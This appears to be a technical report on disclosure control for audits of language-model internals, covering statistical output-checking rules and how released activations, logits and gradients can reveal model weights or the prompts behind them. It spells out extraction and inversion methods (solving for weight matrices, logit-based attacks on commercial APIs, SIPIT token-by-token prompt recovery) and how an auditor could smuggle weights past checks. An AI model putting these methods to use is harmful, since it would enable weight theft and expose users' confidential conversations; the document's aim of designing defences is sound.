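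Safe statistics can still have conditions, such as a minimum number of residual degrees of freedom for a regression. But Ritchie does not accept an unlikely, contrived example of disclosure as a reason to change a safe statistic's rating.

Ritchie gives seven steps for rating a new statistic. He rates the Herfindahl index, for example, as safe. This index measures how far a few firms dominate a market and is the sum of the squared market shares, *H* = Σ *s*ᵢ².

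1. Describe the simplest version of the statistic, which is usually the riskiest. Here that is the plain sum of squares.
2. List what could make it risky: small counts, extreme values, little variation, categorical data, dominance, absolute instead of relative amounts, and other figures that a researcher would probably publish beside it. For the index, the main concern is dominance.
3. Look for any risk from differencing.
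4. Look for problems peculiar to the statistic. The square root of *H* is never smaller than the largest share, so it gives readers an upper limit for that share.
5. Find out whether a correction removes the risk.
6. Weigh the risks, including how easily a researcher could produce a risky version by accident, how much effort an attack would take, what an attacker would gain and how reliable the correction is.
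7. Rate the statistic as safe or unsafe, and record any correction it needs.

The four businesses with sales of 100, 20, 5 and 3 show how much the sixth step matters. Their index, *H*, is 0.637, and its square root is 0.798, close to the largest firm's true share of 0.781. A reader who also knows the total of 128 can work out that the largest firm sold at most about 102. The firm that sold 20 can first subtract its own squared share from *H*, which lowers the limit to 100.2. With only the total, that firm's best estimate was 108.

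Ritchie answers that the total may not be available, that economists mostly calculate the index for markets with real competition, and that the index gives an attacker an upper limit at best. These reasons are sensible for most research, but they concern how people use the index as well as its formula. He admits that the process is subjective and cannot prove a statistic harmless.

### The fourteen classes

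Ritchie's team catalogued about 110 statistics, which was too many for each to have its own rules, so they grouped statistics that have a similar mathematical form, the same risks and the same remedies. For example, pie charts and histograms belong with frequency tables. The October 2023 guide has 14 of these classes, which the team calls "statbarns".

| Class | Example | Rating | State of the evidence |
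|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Table of counts | Unsafe | Very well understood |
| Hypothesis tests | *t*-statistic | Safe | Provisional |
| Correlation coefficients | Regression coefficient | Safe | Confirmed |
| Position | Median | Unsafe | Provisional |
| End points | Maximum | Unsafe | Very well understood |
| Shape | Standard deviation | Safe | Provisional |
| Linear aggregations | Mean, total | Unsafe | Very well understood |
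| Mode | Most common value | Safe | Provisional |
| Non-linear concentration ratios | Herfindahl index | Safe | Provisional |
| Calculated ratios | Odds ratio | Unsafe | Confirmed |
| Survival tables | Share of patients alive after each year | Unsafe | Provisional |
| Gini coefficient | Gini coefficient | Safe | Provisional |
| Linked or multi-level tables | Nested categories | Unknown | Unknown |
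| Clusters | Cluster analysis | Unknown | Unknown |

Half the ratings are provisional, meaning the team extrapolated them from other types of statistic and expects to do substantial further work. Checkers treat the two unknown classes as unsafe.

The list has already changed once. *Towards a comprehensive theory and practice of output SDC* (Derrick, Green and colleagues, 2023), a conference paper written a few months before the guide, put maxima in the same class as medians. The guide separates them because a maximum reveals something about everyone in the sample, while a median does so only to a reader who knows which half a person is in. The number of classes has since stayed the same. *Quantitative Data* gives 14 as of July 2025, 12 of them fully described, and the training slides of October 2025 also list 14 "so far".

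None of these lists has a class for activations, attribution maps, probes or features. The slides call checking AI and machine learning a developing area, but their advice covers models that researchers train on confidential data, where the aim is to protect the data rather than the model.

A checker who used the list anyway would class a linear probe with the correlation coefficients, because it is a kind of regression, and rate it safe. That rating may be right for the texts used to fit the probe, but the number of coefficients still reveals the model's hidden size. It would be better to rate each kind of output separately for each secret, as already proposed.

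### Default-open review and chains of events

A checker examining an unsafe statistic can refuse to release it until someone shows that it carries no meaningful risk (default-closed review), or release it unless someone shows that it does (default-open review). In theory both lead to the same decisions, but in practice a default-closed checker can always think of another "what if", and nobody can rule out every possibility.

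Ritchie prefers default-open review with what he calls chain-of-events reasoning. The checker assumes the output is harmless, tries to describe a specific series of events that would lead to a breach, and judges how plausible that series is.

Ritchie applies this to a scatter plot of hourly wages against age, from 2002, in which one 45-year-old earns far more than others that age. A reader could identify this person if everyone in the data worked for one company and the top earner was obviously its chief executive. The checker can easily find out whether that is so. A reader might also identify the person if the accompanying report mentioned that all the highest earners are lawyers, or if the person had told a friend to look for them in the results, but Ritchie considers both highly unlikely. It is more plausible that the person would recognise themselves, but this would tell them nothing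 new.

A 19-year-old in the plot earns about £70 an hour and could be an actor or a footballer. A default-closed checker would have to rule out any possibility that someone might identify this person, while a default-open checker accepts the possibility but judges the chance to be very small.

The plot also shows the maximum wage at each age, and maxima are unsafe. But even the highest-paid 16-year-old in the sample earned £20 an hour, or about £36,000 a year, twice the average adult wage. Learning that no 16-year-old in the sample earned more than that reveals little, so Ritchie would release the plot.

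He recommends default-open review partly because research outputs are very low risk to begin with. Lowthian and Ritchie give three reasons for this. Whether those reasons apply to model weights is a matter for proposals, but none seems to offer much protection:

- Researchers select their samples in ways that readers cannot easily reconstruct, so nobody can be sure who is in the data. Every sample of prompts, however, passes through the same weights.
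- Researchers transform their data, for example by taking logarithms. An auditor who wants others to trust a finding will normally explain the transformation, and a reader can then allow for it.
- Researchers mostly publish complex models that summarise whole populations. A detailed summary of how a language model works could be a partial description of its weights.

Data centres also have many years of experience with very few problems, and audits of model internals have no such record yet.

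Reasoning about the chain of events that could lead to disclosure carries over better to model internals. To judge whether an output could reveal someone's income, a checker usually has to guess what a neighbour happens to know, whereas the steps from an output to a model weight are mostly calculations the checker can try. It would be reasonable to review each new kind of output as default-closed until someone has tried the known attacks on it, and as default-open afterwards. This would still miss attacks not yet invented.

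### If the auditor might be a thief

The safe ratings and default-open review both assume an honest researcher. Data centres can assume this because output checking is the last of five safeguards, known as the Five Safes. The others are approving the project, vetting and training the people, securing the setting, and limiting the detail in the data. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) explains that a custodian with limited resources can concentrate on some of the five and still control the overall risk. Green and colleagues found that the European Central Bank and the Belgian and Swedish centres checked no outputs and relied on their researchers instead.

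A developer with valuable weights has good reasons to reject this arrangement. Income records have little resale value, but a competitor could use stolen weights immediately. Ritchie argues that a genuine researcher would have to be "extraordinarily incompetent and energetic" to produce a disclosive regression. A competent, determined thief could deliberately construct the kind of unlikely example that Ritchie sets aside, in a class of outputs that checkers barely examine. Vetting a person also doesn't stop an intruder who has stolen that person's password.

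A developer can also vet auditors, bind them by contract and log what they do. An audit involves a few named people, often from a firm that would lose its business if it stole from a client. Logging can be thorough. The research environment described in *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* keeps a copy of every file that a researcher exports and a record of who approved it. Logs deter theft and help to prove it, but they cannot recover stolen weights. Vetting also varies widely. Green and colleagues report that Canada's statistical office carries out stringent background checks, while the European Central Bank asks only for a pledge of secrecy.

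Some protections, such as a limit on the total size of outputs, work even if the auditor is dishonest. Rounding tightens that limit by reducing how much information each output can carry. A percentage rounded to a whole number has 101 possible values, so an auditor could hide fewer than seven bits in it. A probe with 4,097 coefficients of 16 bits each could hide about 65,000 bits, enough for 4,097 of the model's weights at the same precision. A developer can therefore release rounded percentages without worrying much about the auditor's honesty, but needs more confidence in the auditor to release a long series of probes.

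However, vetting is a poor basis for rating a whole class of outputs safe, because a published file also reaches people nobody has vetted. For weights, a safe rating should mean that the output stays harmless even if someone chose the inputs to make it harmful. This proposed standard is stricter than the one Ritchie applies to statistics.

### Questions for a new kind of output

A checker who receives an unfamiliar output from a model's internals has to work out its class from the beginning. The following questions are a proposed adaptation of Ritchie's steps:

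1. Which secret could the output reveal, and who will receive it? Users' messages and weights need different tests.
2. What is the simplest version of the output, and how does it depend on the secret? For a linear probe, the simplest version is a single list of coefficients fitted to the activations of one layer.
3. Can the recipient convert it into something that already has a class? If readers can recover the values from the colours, a heat map of average scores is a table of means.
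4. What else does the recipient have? This includes earlier outputs, published facts about the architecture and any ability to query the model.
5. Do more observations hide the secret, as they can with users' messages, or expose it, as they can with weights?
6. Could someone choose prompts that make the output give the secret away?
7. How much would an attack cost, and what would the attacker gain? Counting a probe's coefficients costs nothing, but it reveals only the hidden size.
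8. Would rounding, averaging or leaving something out remove the risk and keep the finding? An auditor who wants to show that a probe works may need to publish only its accuracy.

If the checker cannot answer one of these questions, the output should count as unsafe until someone has studied it, as linked tables and clusters do.

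## When activations and logits reveal the model's weights

Working out a model's weights from its outputs means solving equations in which the weights are the unknowns. Each number an auditor takes away may supply one equation. A checker can therefore test some outputs for disclosure by counting equations, provided it is clear which weights each number depends on.

### Solving for one weight matrix

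Each layer of a language model combines several smaller steps. The most common is a linear step, which multiplies an input vector *x* by a weight matrix *W* and adds a constant vector *b*:

*y* = *W x* + *b*

In the tiny model described earlier, two records were enough to work out the two secret weights. If the model also adds a constant, there are three unknowns, and finding them takes three records. For example, if inputs of (0, 0) give 3, (1, 0) give 5 and (0, 1) give 2, then the constant is 3, the first weight is 5 − 3 = 2 and the second weight is 2 − 3 = −1.

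The same subtraction works at any size. If *x* has *d* entries, the recipient needs *d* + 1 pairs of inputs and outputs, from (*x*₀, *y*₀) to (*x*_d, *y*_d). Subtracting the first pair from each of the others removes *b*:

*y*ᵢ − *y*₀ = *W* (*x*ᵢ − *x*₀)

Now write the *d* input differences as the columns of a matrix *X*, and the output differences as the columns of *Y*. Then *Y* = *W X*, so

*W* = *Y X*⁻¹ and *b* = *y*₀ − *W x*₀

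The inverse exists if the inputs are affinely independent, meaning that no input is a linear combination of the others with coefficients that add up to 1. If every message starts with the same ten words, those words produce the same activations each time, so the recipient learns nothing new from the repeats.

For *d* = 4,096, the recipient needs 4,097 token positions, or about nine messages of 500 tokens. Each position supplies two vectors of 4,096 numbers, so at two bytes per number the file takes up about 67 MB. That is about twice the size of the matrix *W*, which has 4,096² entries and takes up about 34 MB. The file contains no weights, but an ordinary laptop could calculate *W* from it.

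*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the method extends to whole networks of a simple kind. (Its "probes" are test inputs, not classifiers.) These networks alternate linear steps with a fixed, invertible function such as tanh. Each step's output determines the next step's input, so the same test inputs work for every step, and their number only has to exceed the width of the widest step. A network with 32 steps of width 4,096 would need 4,097 test inputs if the recipient has all the activations. With only the final outputs, the general guarantee requires two inputs per weight, plus one more, or about 1.07 billion in total.

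Sarangi and colleagues tested their ideas on small networks and left language models to future work. Their results for attention also omit the normalisation steps and feed-forward networks found in real models. But a recipient who has the inputs and outputs of one linear step can solve for its matrix without a theorem about the rest of the model.

### One side of a step, or both sides of a layer

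A recipient who has only the outputs *y* cannot solve for *W*, because many combinations of weights and inputs produce the same outputs. For any invertible matrix *S*, the weights *W S*⁻¹ and inputs *S x* give exactly the same outputs as *W* and *x*. A recipient who has only the inputs learns even less about *W*, because the inputs don't depend on it.

Auditors often record the vector at the end of each layer. Two consecutive recordings then lie on either side of a whole layer, which includes attention and a small network. The small network alone calculates

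*y* = *W*₂ *f*(*W*₁ *x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

where *f* is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. Without the values in the middle, the recipient has no linear equations to solve. The function may also destroy information. One common choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, and Sarangi and colleagues proved that no finite set of inputs and final outputs can distinguish all ReLU networks. However, if the auditor also recorded the values just after *f*, the recipient has both sides of the last linear step and can solve for *W*₂. The checker therefore needs to know exactly where in the layer each vector came from.

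Weights can sometimes be recovered even through a nonlinear step. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied the simplest form of attention, with one set of attention weights (a "head") and a single number as output, and showed how to recover its parameters from carefully chosen inputs. When the input is a single token, there are no other tokens to compare it with, so *d* such queries give one vector of weights directly. With two tokens, attention reduces to a simple curve that can be inverted, so each query gives one linear equation in the entries of a *d* × *d* matrix. The method takes *d*² + *d* queries in total, one for each unknown.

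Most models have several heads in each layer, and Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that different weights can then produce identical outputs, so the outputs can't show which weights are the real ones. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) studies exact recovery in this harder case. The ambiguity does little to protect a developer, because a thief needs only one set of weights that works. Sarangi and colleagues aim to recover such a set for a stack of attention steps. For *d* = 4,096 and 32 heads, their method needs 266,241 specially designed inputs and the activations after every step.

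Both methods let the attacker feed in any vectors, whereas a user can only type tokens. But an auditor with white-box access may be able to choose *x* directly by overwriting activations. That auditor already knows *x* and only needs to export *y*, in a file of about 34 MB that seems to contain one side of a linear step. A sensible proposal is to treat a vector as released if the recipient knows it or can calculate it.

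### What logits reveal

Logits come from a linear step with no constant, *z* = *W h*, where *h* is the final activation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the output matrix *W* has 100,000 rows but only *d* columns. Every logit vector is a sum of multiples of those *d* columns.

With a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden size of two, for example, each logit vector is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane through the origin. Two points in different directions from the origin determine the plane, and a third adds no new direction. In a real model with hidden size *d*, new logit vectors stop adding directions after *d* of them, so anyone who collects slightly more than *d* vectors can determine the hidden size. Each vector needs to include the logits of only slightly more than *d* tokens, rather than the full vocabulary. For *d* = 4,096, the file is about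 34 MB.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact to attack commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They first tested the attack on six open models, and for five of them their estimate of the hidden size was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, because at normal precision the model effectively uses only 757 directions.

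The same logits reveal the output matrix *W* up to an unknown linear transformation. The attacker gets *W G*, where *G* is an unknown invertible *d* × *d* matrix, and cannot recover *W* from it because both matrices can produce the same logits: (*W G*)(*G*⁻¹*h*) = *W h*. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and *d* = 4,096, this still reduces the number of unknowns from about 410 million to 17 million.

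OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues pushed four new tokens at a time into the top five and compared each with a fixed reference token to reconstruct the full logit vector. With OpenAI's permission, they attacked five models that were available in January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of finding the output matrix |
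|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The team saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer.

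*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) builds on a further constraint that Carlini and colleagues had described. Most models normalise the final activation, which places it on a sphere, and the output matrix stretches the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who finds the ellipse can narrow *G* down to a rotation or reflection. But the ellipse has *d*(*d* + 3)/2 unknown coefficients and each logit vector supplies only one equation, so for *d* = 4,096 the attacker needs about 8.4 million logit vectors.

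Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a model with a hidden size of 64. They estimated that collecting enough outputs would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights. Their rough extrapolation is that fitting the larger model's ellipse would take thousands of years with known methods. They also found that, by late 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

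An auditor on the developer's servers can record logits directly, avoiding the fees and restrictions. The file would still be easy to notice, because 8.4 million vectors, each cut down to 4,096 tokens, take up about 69 GB.

A recipient can find *G* more easily by combining logits with activations. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a full list of output probabilities reveals the final activation up to a linear transformation, so a recipient who has the logits for a prompt can calculate *G*⁻¹*h*. If an auditor separately releases the true *h* for 4,096 suitable prompts, the recipient can solve for *G* and then for the exact output matrix. This works even though the released activations come from only one side of the linear step, because the logits supply the other side.

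### Imitating the model

A competitor may not need the weights if it can train another model to behave the same way. Hurel and colleagues call this capability reconstruction. Developers often train a small "student" model to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher", a technique called distillation. Activations can help because the student can also learn to match the teacher's intermediate steps.

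*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) measured how much activations help in training a student model, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, as the teacher. Students trained on both logits and activations did 2–3% better than students trained on logits alone. Both groups did 4–9% better than students trained without a teacher. But the students were cut-down versions of the teacher, so they started with some of its weights. A thief would not have those weights, so the result may not show how much activations would help a thief.

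Imitation also takes a lot of data. Recording the activations for one million tokens at every layer of a 32-layer model with *d* = 4,096 would produce about 262 GB, and a million tokens is a small training set. The 200 vectors in the hypothetical audit would contribute almost nothing to training an imitation.

Logits may support another kind of imitation. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arranged logits in a large table, with a row for each prompt and columns for possible continuations. They found that they could approximate the rest of the table by combining a fairly small number of rows. This let them generate coherent answers to a prompt from a model's logits on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. With OLMo-1b, a small open model, the results were closer to the real model than earlier versions saved during its training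 were. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) develops the theory further.

This method needs a great many logits, but it shows that a checker cannot judge logits by their prompts alone, because logits from harmless prompts may help someone predict the model's answers to harmful ones. There is no sharp threshold here either, because the approximation improves gradually as the recipient uses more rows.

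### A proposed rule for counting equations

Exact recovery does have a threshold, which suggests a rule that statistical agencies don't have. The proposed rule is to count the independent equations that all released outputs supply for each weight matrix, and to keep that count well below the number of unknowns.

The checker has to count equations and unknowns row by row, because each entry of *y* depends on a single row of *W* and one constant, which together make *d* + 1 unknowns. Suppose *d* is 4,096 and an auditor releases 4,097 complete input vectors, but only the same single entry of each output. The recipient can solve for every weight in the corresponding row, even though there are only 4,097 equations for the matrix's 16.8 million unknowns, or 0.02%. When the outputs are complete vectors, the checker can compare the number of independent positions with *d* + 1.

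To protect the weights, the unknowns must outnumber the observations, whereas the test of residual degrees of freedom requires at least ten more observations than coefficients.

A margin of ten would also be far too small. With *n* independent pairs, the recipient can already predict the output for any input that is a suitable combination of the recorded ones. At 4,087 positions, ten short of the full number, the recipient could predict the output for almost any input. At 200 positions, the recipient has 4.9% of the equations. A developer could set the limit at 10%, or 409 positions, but this would be a convention, like the statistical threshold of ten, and no experiment supports it.

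Gradients can supply further equations about the same weights, so they need a count of their own.

### Rounding, noise and pooled results

Rounding outputs may raise the number of positions an attacker needs, but it is not a reason to relax the limit. A 16-bit copy of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 268 million bits. If an auditor rounds outputs to 4 bits per entry, 4,097 outputs contain only about 67 million bits, too few to determine the matrix at full precision. Carlini and colleagues use similar reasoning to find the minimum number of queries for an attack. But 67 million bits is enough for a 4-bit copy of the matrix, and they note that models generally work well with 4-bit weights. When they stored Llama-7B's weights at 8 and 4 bits, their attack found the same hidden size with the same number of queries.

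Adding random noise to the outputs makes the equations inexact, but a recipient with extra observations can average much of the error away. In an ordinary regression, quadrupling the number of observations halves the typical error in the coefficients. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, their method still gives a close estimate when every answer is slightly wrong. Carlini and colleagues considered noise as a defence and pointed out that it makes the outputs less useful. In their test, the noise stayed the same whenever someone repeated a prompt. If the noise changed each time, an attacker could repeat the prompt 100 times and average the answers to reduce the error by a factor of ten.

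Averaging activations gives the weights no extra protection. In a linear step, the average output equals *W* times the average input, plus *b*. An average input and its average output therefore supply as many equations as the input and output at a single position, and 4,097 independent pairs would reveal *W* exactly.

**Low-rank structure.** A matrix may have fewer unknowns than entries. In attention, one *d* × *d* matrix is often the product of two much narrower ones. If *d* = 4,096 and the narrow side is 128, the product has about one million free parameters instead of 16.8 million. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed that the number of queries needed to recover the matrix falls roughly in proportion, so a checker who counted all the entries would set the query limit about 16 times too high.

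The inputs may also vary in fewer than *d* directions, and the recipient then needs fewer positions to copy how the matrix behaves in practice. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measured this with ten million activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors passed between layers had an effective rank of about 90% of the maximum, while the attention outputs had about 60%. For *d* = 4,096, this would lower the threshold to about 3,700 positions for inputs like the vectors passed between layers, and to about 2,500 for inputs as concentrated as the attention outputs. The developer can measure the rank and give the checker the lower threshold.

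Two auditors who each release 2,100 positions are both well short of 4,097, but if their inputs are independent, anyone with both files can solve for the matrix. The limit therefore has to apply to all releases from the model combined, which is another reason to record every release. Restarting the count for each version of the model would also be risky. Further training may change a matrix only slightly, so records from the old version could still give a good approximation of the new matrix.

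### Data volume and low-risk outputs

Counting equations works only for attacks that the checker knows about. The limit on total output size suggested earlier also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, no attacker can steal more than 10 GB of data.

However, the right limit depends on what is secret. A 10 GB limit would block a copy of a model with eight billion weights at 16 bits per weight, which takes up 16 GB, but it would allow a 4-bit copy, which takes up only 4 GB. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns of this danger in its title. Even without compression, 10 GB would hold about 300 of the 34 MB matrices.

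Volume limits are also harder to apply to audits than to ordinary servers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* notes that a server answering users has one predictable task and sends results in a consistent format. An auditor might export a short table one day and a large set of vectors the next. A workable proposal is to add up the size of all outputs automatically, and to count equations whenever a file contains activations or logits.

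By either measure, many of the results that auditors most want to report carry little risk of revealing the model's weights. The table compares some of these results with one 34 MB matrix, assuming 16 bits per number.

| Output | Numbers | Size compared with the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe | 1 | Less than 0.00001% |
| Probe scores for 1,000 messages | 1,000 | 0.006% |
| Average activation over 200 messages | 4,096 | 0.02% |
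| Plot of 5,000 tokens in two dimensions | 10,000 | 0.06% |
| 200 activation vectors | 819,200 | 4.9% |

These percentages are upper limits on how much of the matrix each output could contain, and the real risk is usually much lower. A probe score depends on almost all of the model's weights through many nonlinear steps, so someone who sees only the score has one complicated equation with billions of unknowns. An accuracy figure reduces many scores to the share that were right.

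The 200 vectors are also within the proposed 10% limit, as long as earlier releases have not used it up. This result applies only to the weights, not to the other secrets.

Single numbers are low-risk only in small quantities. Carlini and colleagues recovered babbage's output matrix from individual log-probabilities, using millions of queries. A list of one neuron's values can expose a row of weights if the recipient has the matching inputs. A checker can approve accuracy figures with little scrutiny, but should treat a file of several thousand scores per neuron as a set of equations that the recipient might solve for the weights.

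## When activations reveal the text that produced them

Activations can also reveal the text that a model was processing. How much this matters depends on who supplied the text. An auditor who records activations on their own test prompts learns nothing new about those prompts. But if the activations come from customers' conversations or training documents, and a recipient can turn them back into words, releasing the activations amounts to releasing the text.

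Developers often place hidden instructions, called a system message, before whatever a person types, so the activations recorded during an auditor's prompt may depend on those instructions too. One proposal is to classify each activation vector by all the text in the model's context up to that token, including system messages and any retrieved documents.

### Why different prompts give different activations

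*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. "Almost surely" means exceptions exist but have zero probability.

A tiny model with one weight, *w*, might give the activation 2*w* for one prompt and *w*² for another. The two activations are equal only if *w* is 0 or 2. Developers start training from random weights, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 2.

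The same idea works for full-sized models because they mostly use smooth functions. For such functions, two prompts give the same vector either for every choice of weights or only for choices that together have zero probability. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They then prove that ordinary training cannot move random starting weights to one of the exceptional choices.

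The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, so two vectors could still be too close to tell apart in practice. To check, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches in any model they tested. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.129 apart, well above the 0.000001 cutoff for a match.

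### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Even if only one prompt fits a vector, finding it may be hard. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, avoids this search by using the activations from every position in one layer.

An activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones. The first vector therefore depends only on the first token, so the recipient can run candidate tokens through the model until one produces a matching vector. They keep that token and repeat the search for each later position. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, recovering a 20-token text takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million. SIPIT also uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

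Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, using GPT-2 Small. It recovered every token, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour. They also stored the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits each and recovered 50 ten-token prompts without error. That experiment rounded the weights, not the activations, so it does not show whether rounding an output would protect the text.

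Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different method to recover text from the last layer of GPT-2 Small. For each position, they adjusted an artificial input vector until the model reproduced the recorded activation, then looked for the nearest real token. This recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and a longer search that checked more tokens recovered 97.5%. SIPIT was faster and made no errors on a shared set of 100 prompts.

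Most of the mistakes in this study involved very common words, such as "the" and "of", which have many close neighbours among the model's token vectors. Names, technical terms and digits were rarely wrong, so an imperfect recovery may still expose a customer's name or account number. The recipient can also tell where the recovery failed without seeing the original, because the activations stop matching after a wrong token.

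### Longer messages and recipients without the weights

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, name a safety auditor as a possible attacker. They recovered most of a 4,112-token medical query using the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the activations from its middle layer, scoring 87 out of 100 for matching tokens.

In their other main method, which does not need the weights, the attacker records activations on their own texts and trains a second model, an inverter, to translate activations into words. For Llama-3.1-8B, an inverter exactly recovered 61% of short instructions, which averaged 26 tokens and resembled its training examples. Another inverter, trained on about 9,500 general texts, recovered much of the wording of long mental health questions but produced nothing meaningful for programming questions.

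Choosing a later layer gives little protection, since SIPIT took only slightly longer on later layers. Other attacks did worse on them. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that early layers leak more than later ones, and in Dong and colleagues' weight-based attacks on Llama-2, exact recovery of short prompts fell from 53% at layer 2 to 4% at layer 32. Given SIPIT's results, these declines partly reflect weaker methods.

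### Logits and single vectors

Logits and next-token probabilities can also reveal a prompt, but less reliably. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) presents SODA, an algorithm that uses a model's weights to search for a prompt that produces the observed logits. With the full logits for one next token, SODA recovered 98.5% of five-token random prompts from a model with 33 million weights, but only 13.6% of ten-token ones. For Qwen-2.5-3B, it recovered 42% of the five-token prompts and none of the ten-token ones. Ordinary text was easier to recover than random tokens, and the longest text SODA recovered had 17 tokens.

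Releasing only the highest logits may not protect the prompt much. SODA recovered 92% of prompts of up to three tokens from the top 100 of 50,257 logits, and 35% from the top ten. With the top ten logits for each of 25 output tokens, it recovered 91%.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* introduces PILS, a method that trains an inverter to recover prompts from the probabilities for a series of output tokens, without needing the model's weights. It exactly recovered 60% of programming prompts to Llama 2 Chat, up from the previous best of 17%, but only 13% of a set of conversational prompts.

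The same experiments suggest how much a single activation reveals. The full probabilities for one next token determine the last-layer activation up to a linear transformation, so an inverter trained on them gets much the same information as it would from that activation. With one token's probabilities, PILS exactly recovered 24% of prompts that resembled its training data and 3% of programming prompts, and it got most of the tokens right in both cases. Someone with a single activation may therefore be unable to recover a message's exact wording but still recover much of its content.

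Output text reveals much less about a prompt than activations do. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, gave GPT-4o four examples and asked it to infer prompts from a model's answers. GPT-4o recovered 4% of user prompts exactly and no system messages.

### What a recipient needs

| Method | Released data | What else the recipient needs | Exact recovery |
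|---|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | Activations at every token, from one layer | The weights | 100% of 20-token prompts |
| Inverter tested by Dong and colleagues | Activations at every token, from one layer | Many other texts and their activations | 61% of short instructions |
| SODA | Logits for one next token | The weights | 98.5% of five-token prompts, 13.6% of ten-token prompts |
| PILS | Probabilities for a series of output tokens | Many other prompts and their probabilities | 60% of programming prompts |

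The rates come from different models and texts, so they do not rank the methods.

After leaving the developer's site, an auditor of a closed model usually has neither its weights nor a way to record new activations, because a public interface returns only text. The auditor could train an inverter on activations exported earlier, but 9,500 texts of up to 256 tokens each would produce as many as 2.4 million vectors. The limit of 409 positions proposed for protecting a weight matrix would prevent the auditor from exporting that many. The auditor could instead train the inverter on the developer's servers, but would then have to export a file containing hundreds of millions of numbers.

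A related model may be enough to recover the text, however. Dong and colleagues trained an inverter on Llama-3.1 and found that it worked almost as well on Llama-3. A developer that has published the weights of a similar model should therefore assume that outsiders can attempt recovery. The weights of the audited model could also become public later, through theft or deliberate release, when a medical conversation may still need to be confidential. Anyone who had kept the model's activations could then decode them.

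Activations can also reveal the auditor's secret test prompts to the developer, who already has the weights. If the 200 vectors in the hypothetical audit come from every token of a secret prompt, the developer's checker can use SIPIT to recover the prompt. With only one vector per prompt, recovery would be harder, but the checker could still confirm a guess.

A checker can use the same test to verify the auditor's statement of which texts produced an output. The checker runs those texts through the model again and compares the vectors. Since different prompts give different activations, a close match is strong evidence that the statement is true. A program could do this without showing the prompts to the developer's staff, although the developer would have to agree not to log them.

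### Averaging over tokens or documents

An auditor might replace the activations for a message with their average. The closest evidence on whether that average reveals the message comes from text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector and are typically averages over its tokens. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, which guesses a text, computes its embedding and uses the difference from the target embedding to correct the guess. The attacker must be able to run candidate texts through the embedding model but does not need its weights.

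Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from one model's embeddings. With another embedding model, the rate was 61% for 32-token passages and 8% for passages of about 81 tokens. It also recovered 89% of the full names in short clinical notes. Embedding models learn to give similar texts similar vectors, so these rates may not apply to averages of a language model's activations. They do show that averaging over the tokens of one short text does not reliably prevent its recovery.

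None of these experiments averaged activations over several documents. Averaging over more people should make each person's wording harder to recover, which is the purpose of a threshold rule, but nobody has measured how many people are enough.

An average over many texts may still reveal whether it includes a particular one. Suppose an auditor releases the average of one 4,096-entry vector from each of 200 messages. A recipient who has the model's weights and a list of 1,000 messages that includes all 200 can compute the vector for each message on the list. The average then gives 4,096 equations for 1,000 unknowns, which are each message's share of the average. If the vectors are linearly independent, the only solution is 1/200 for every message in the average and zero for the others. The answer would be less certain if the list omitted some of the 200 messages.

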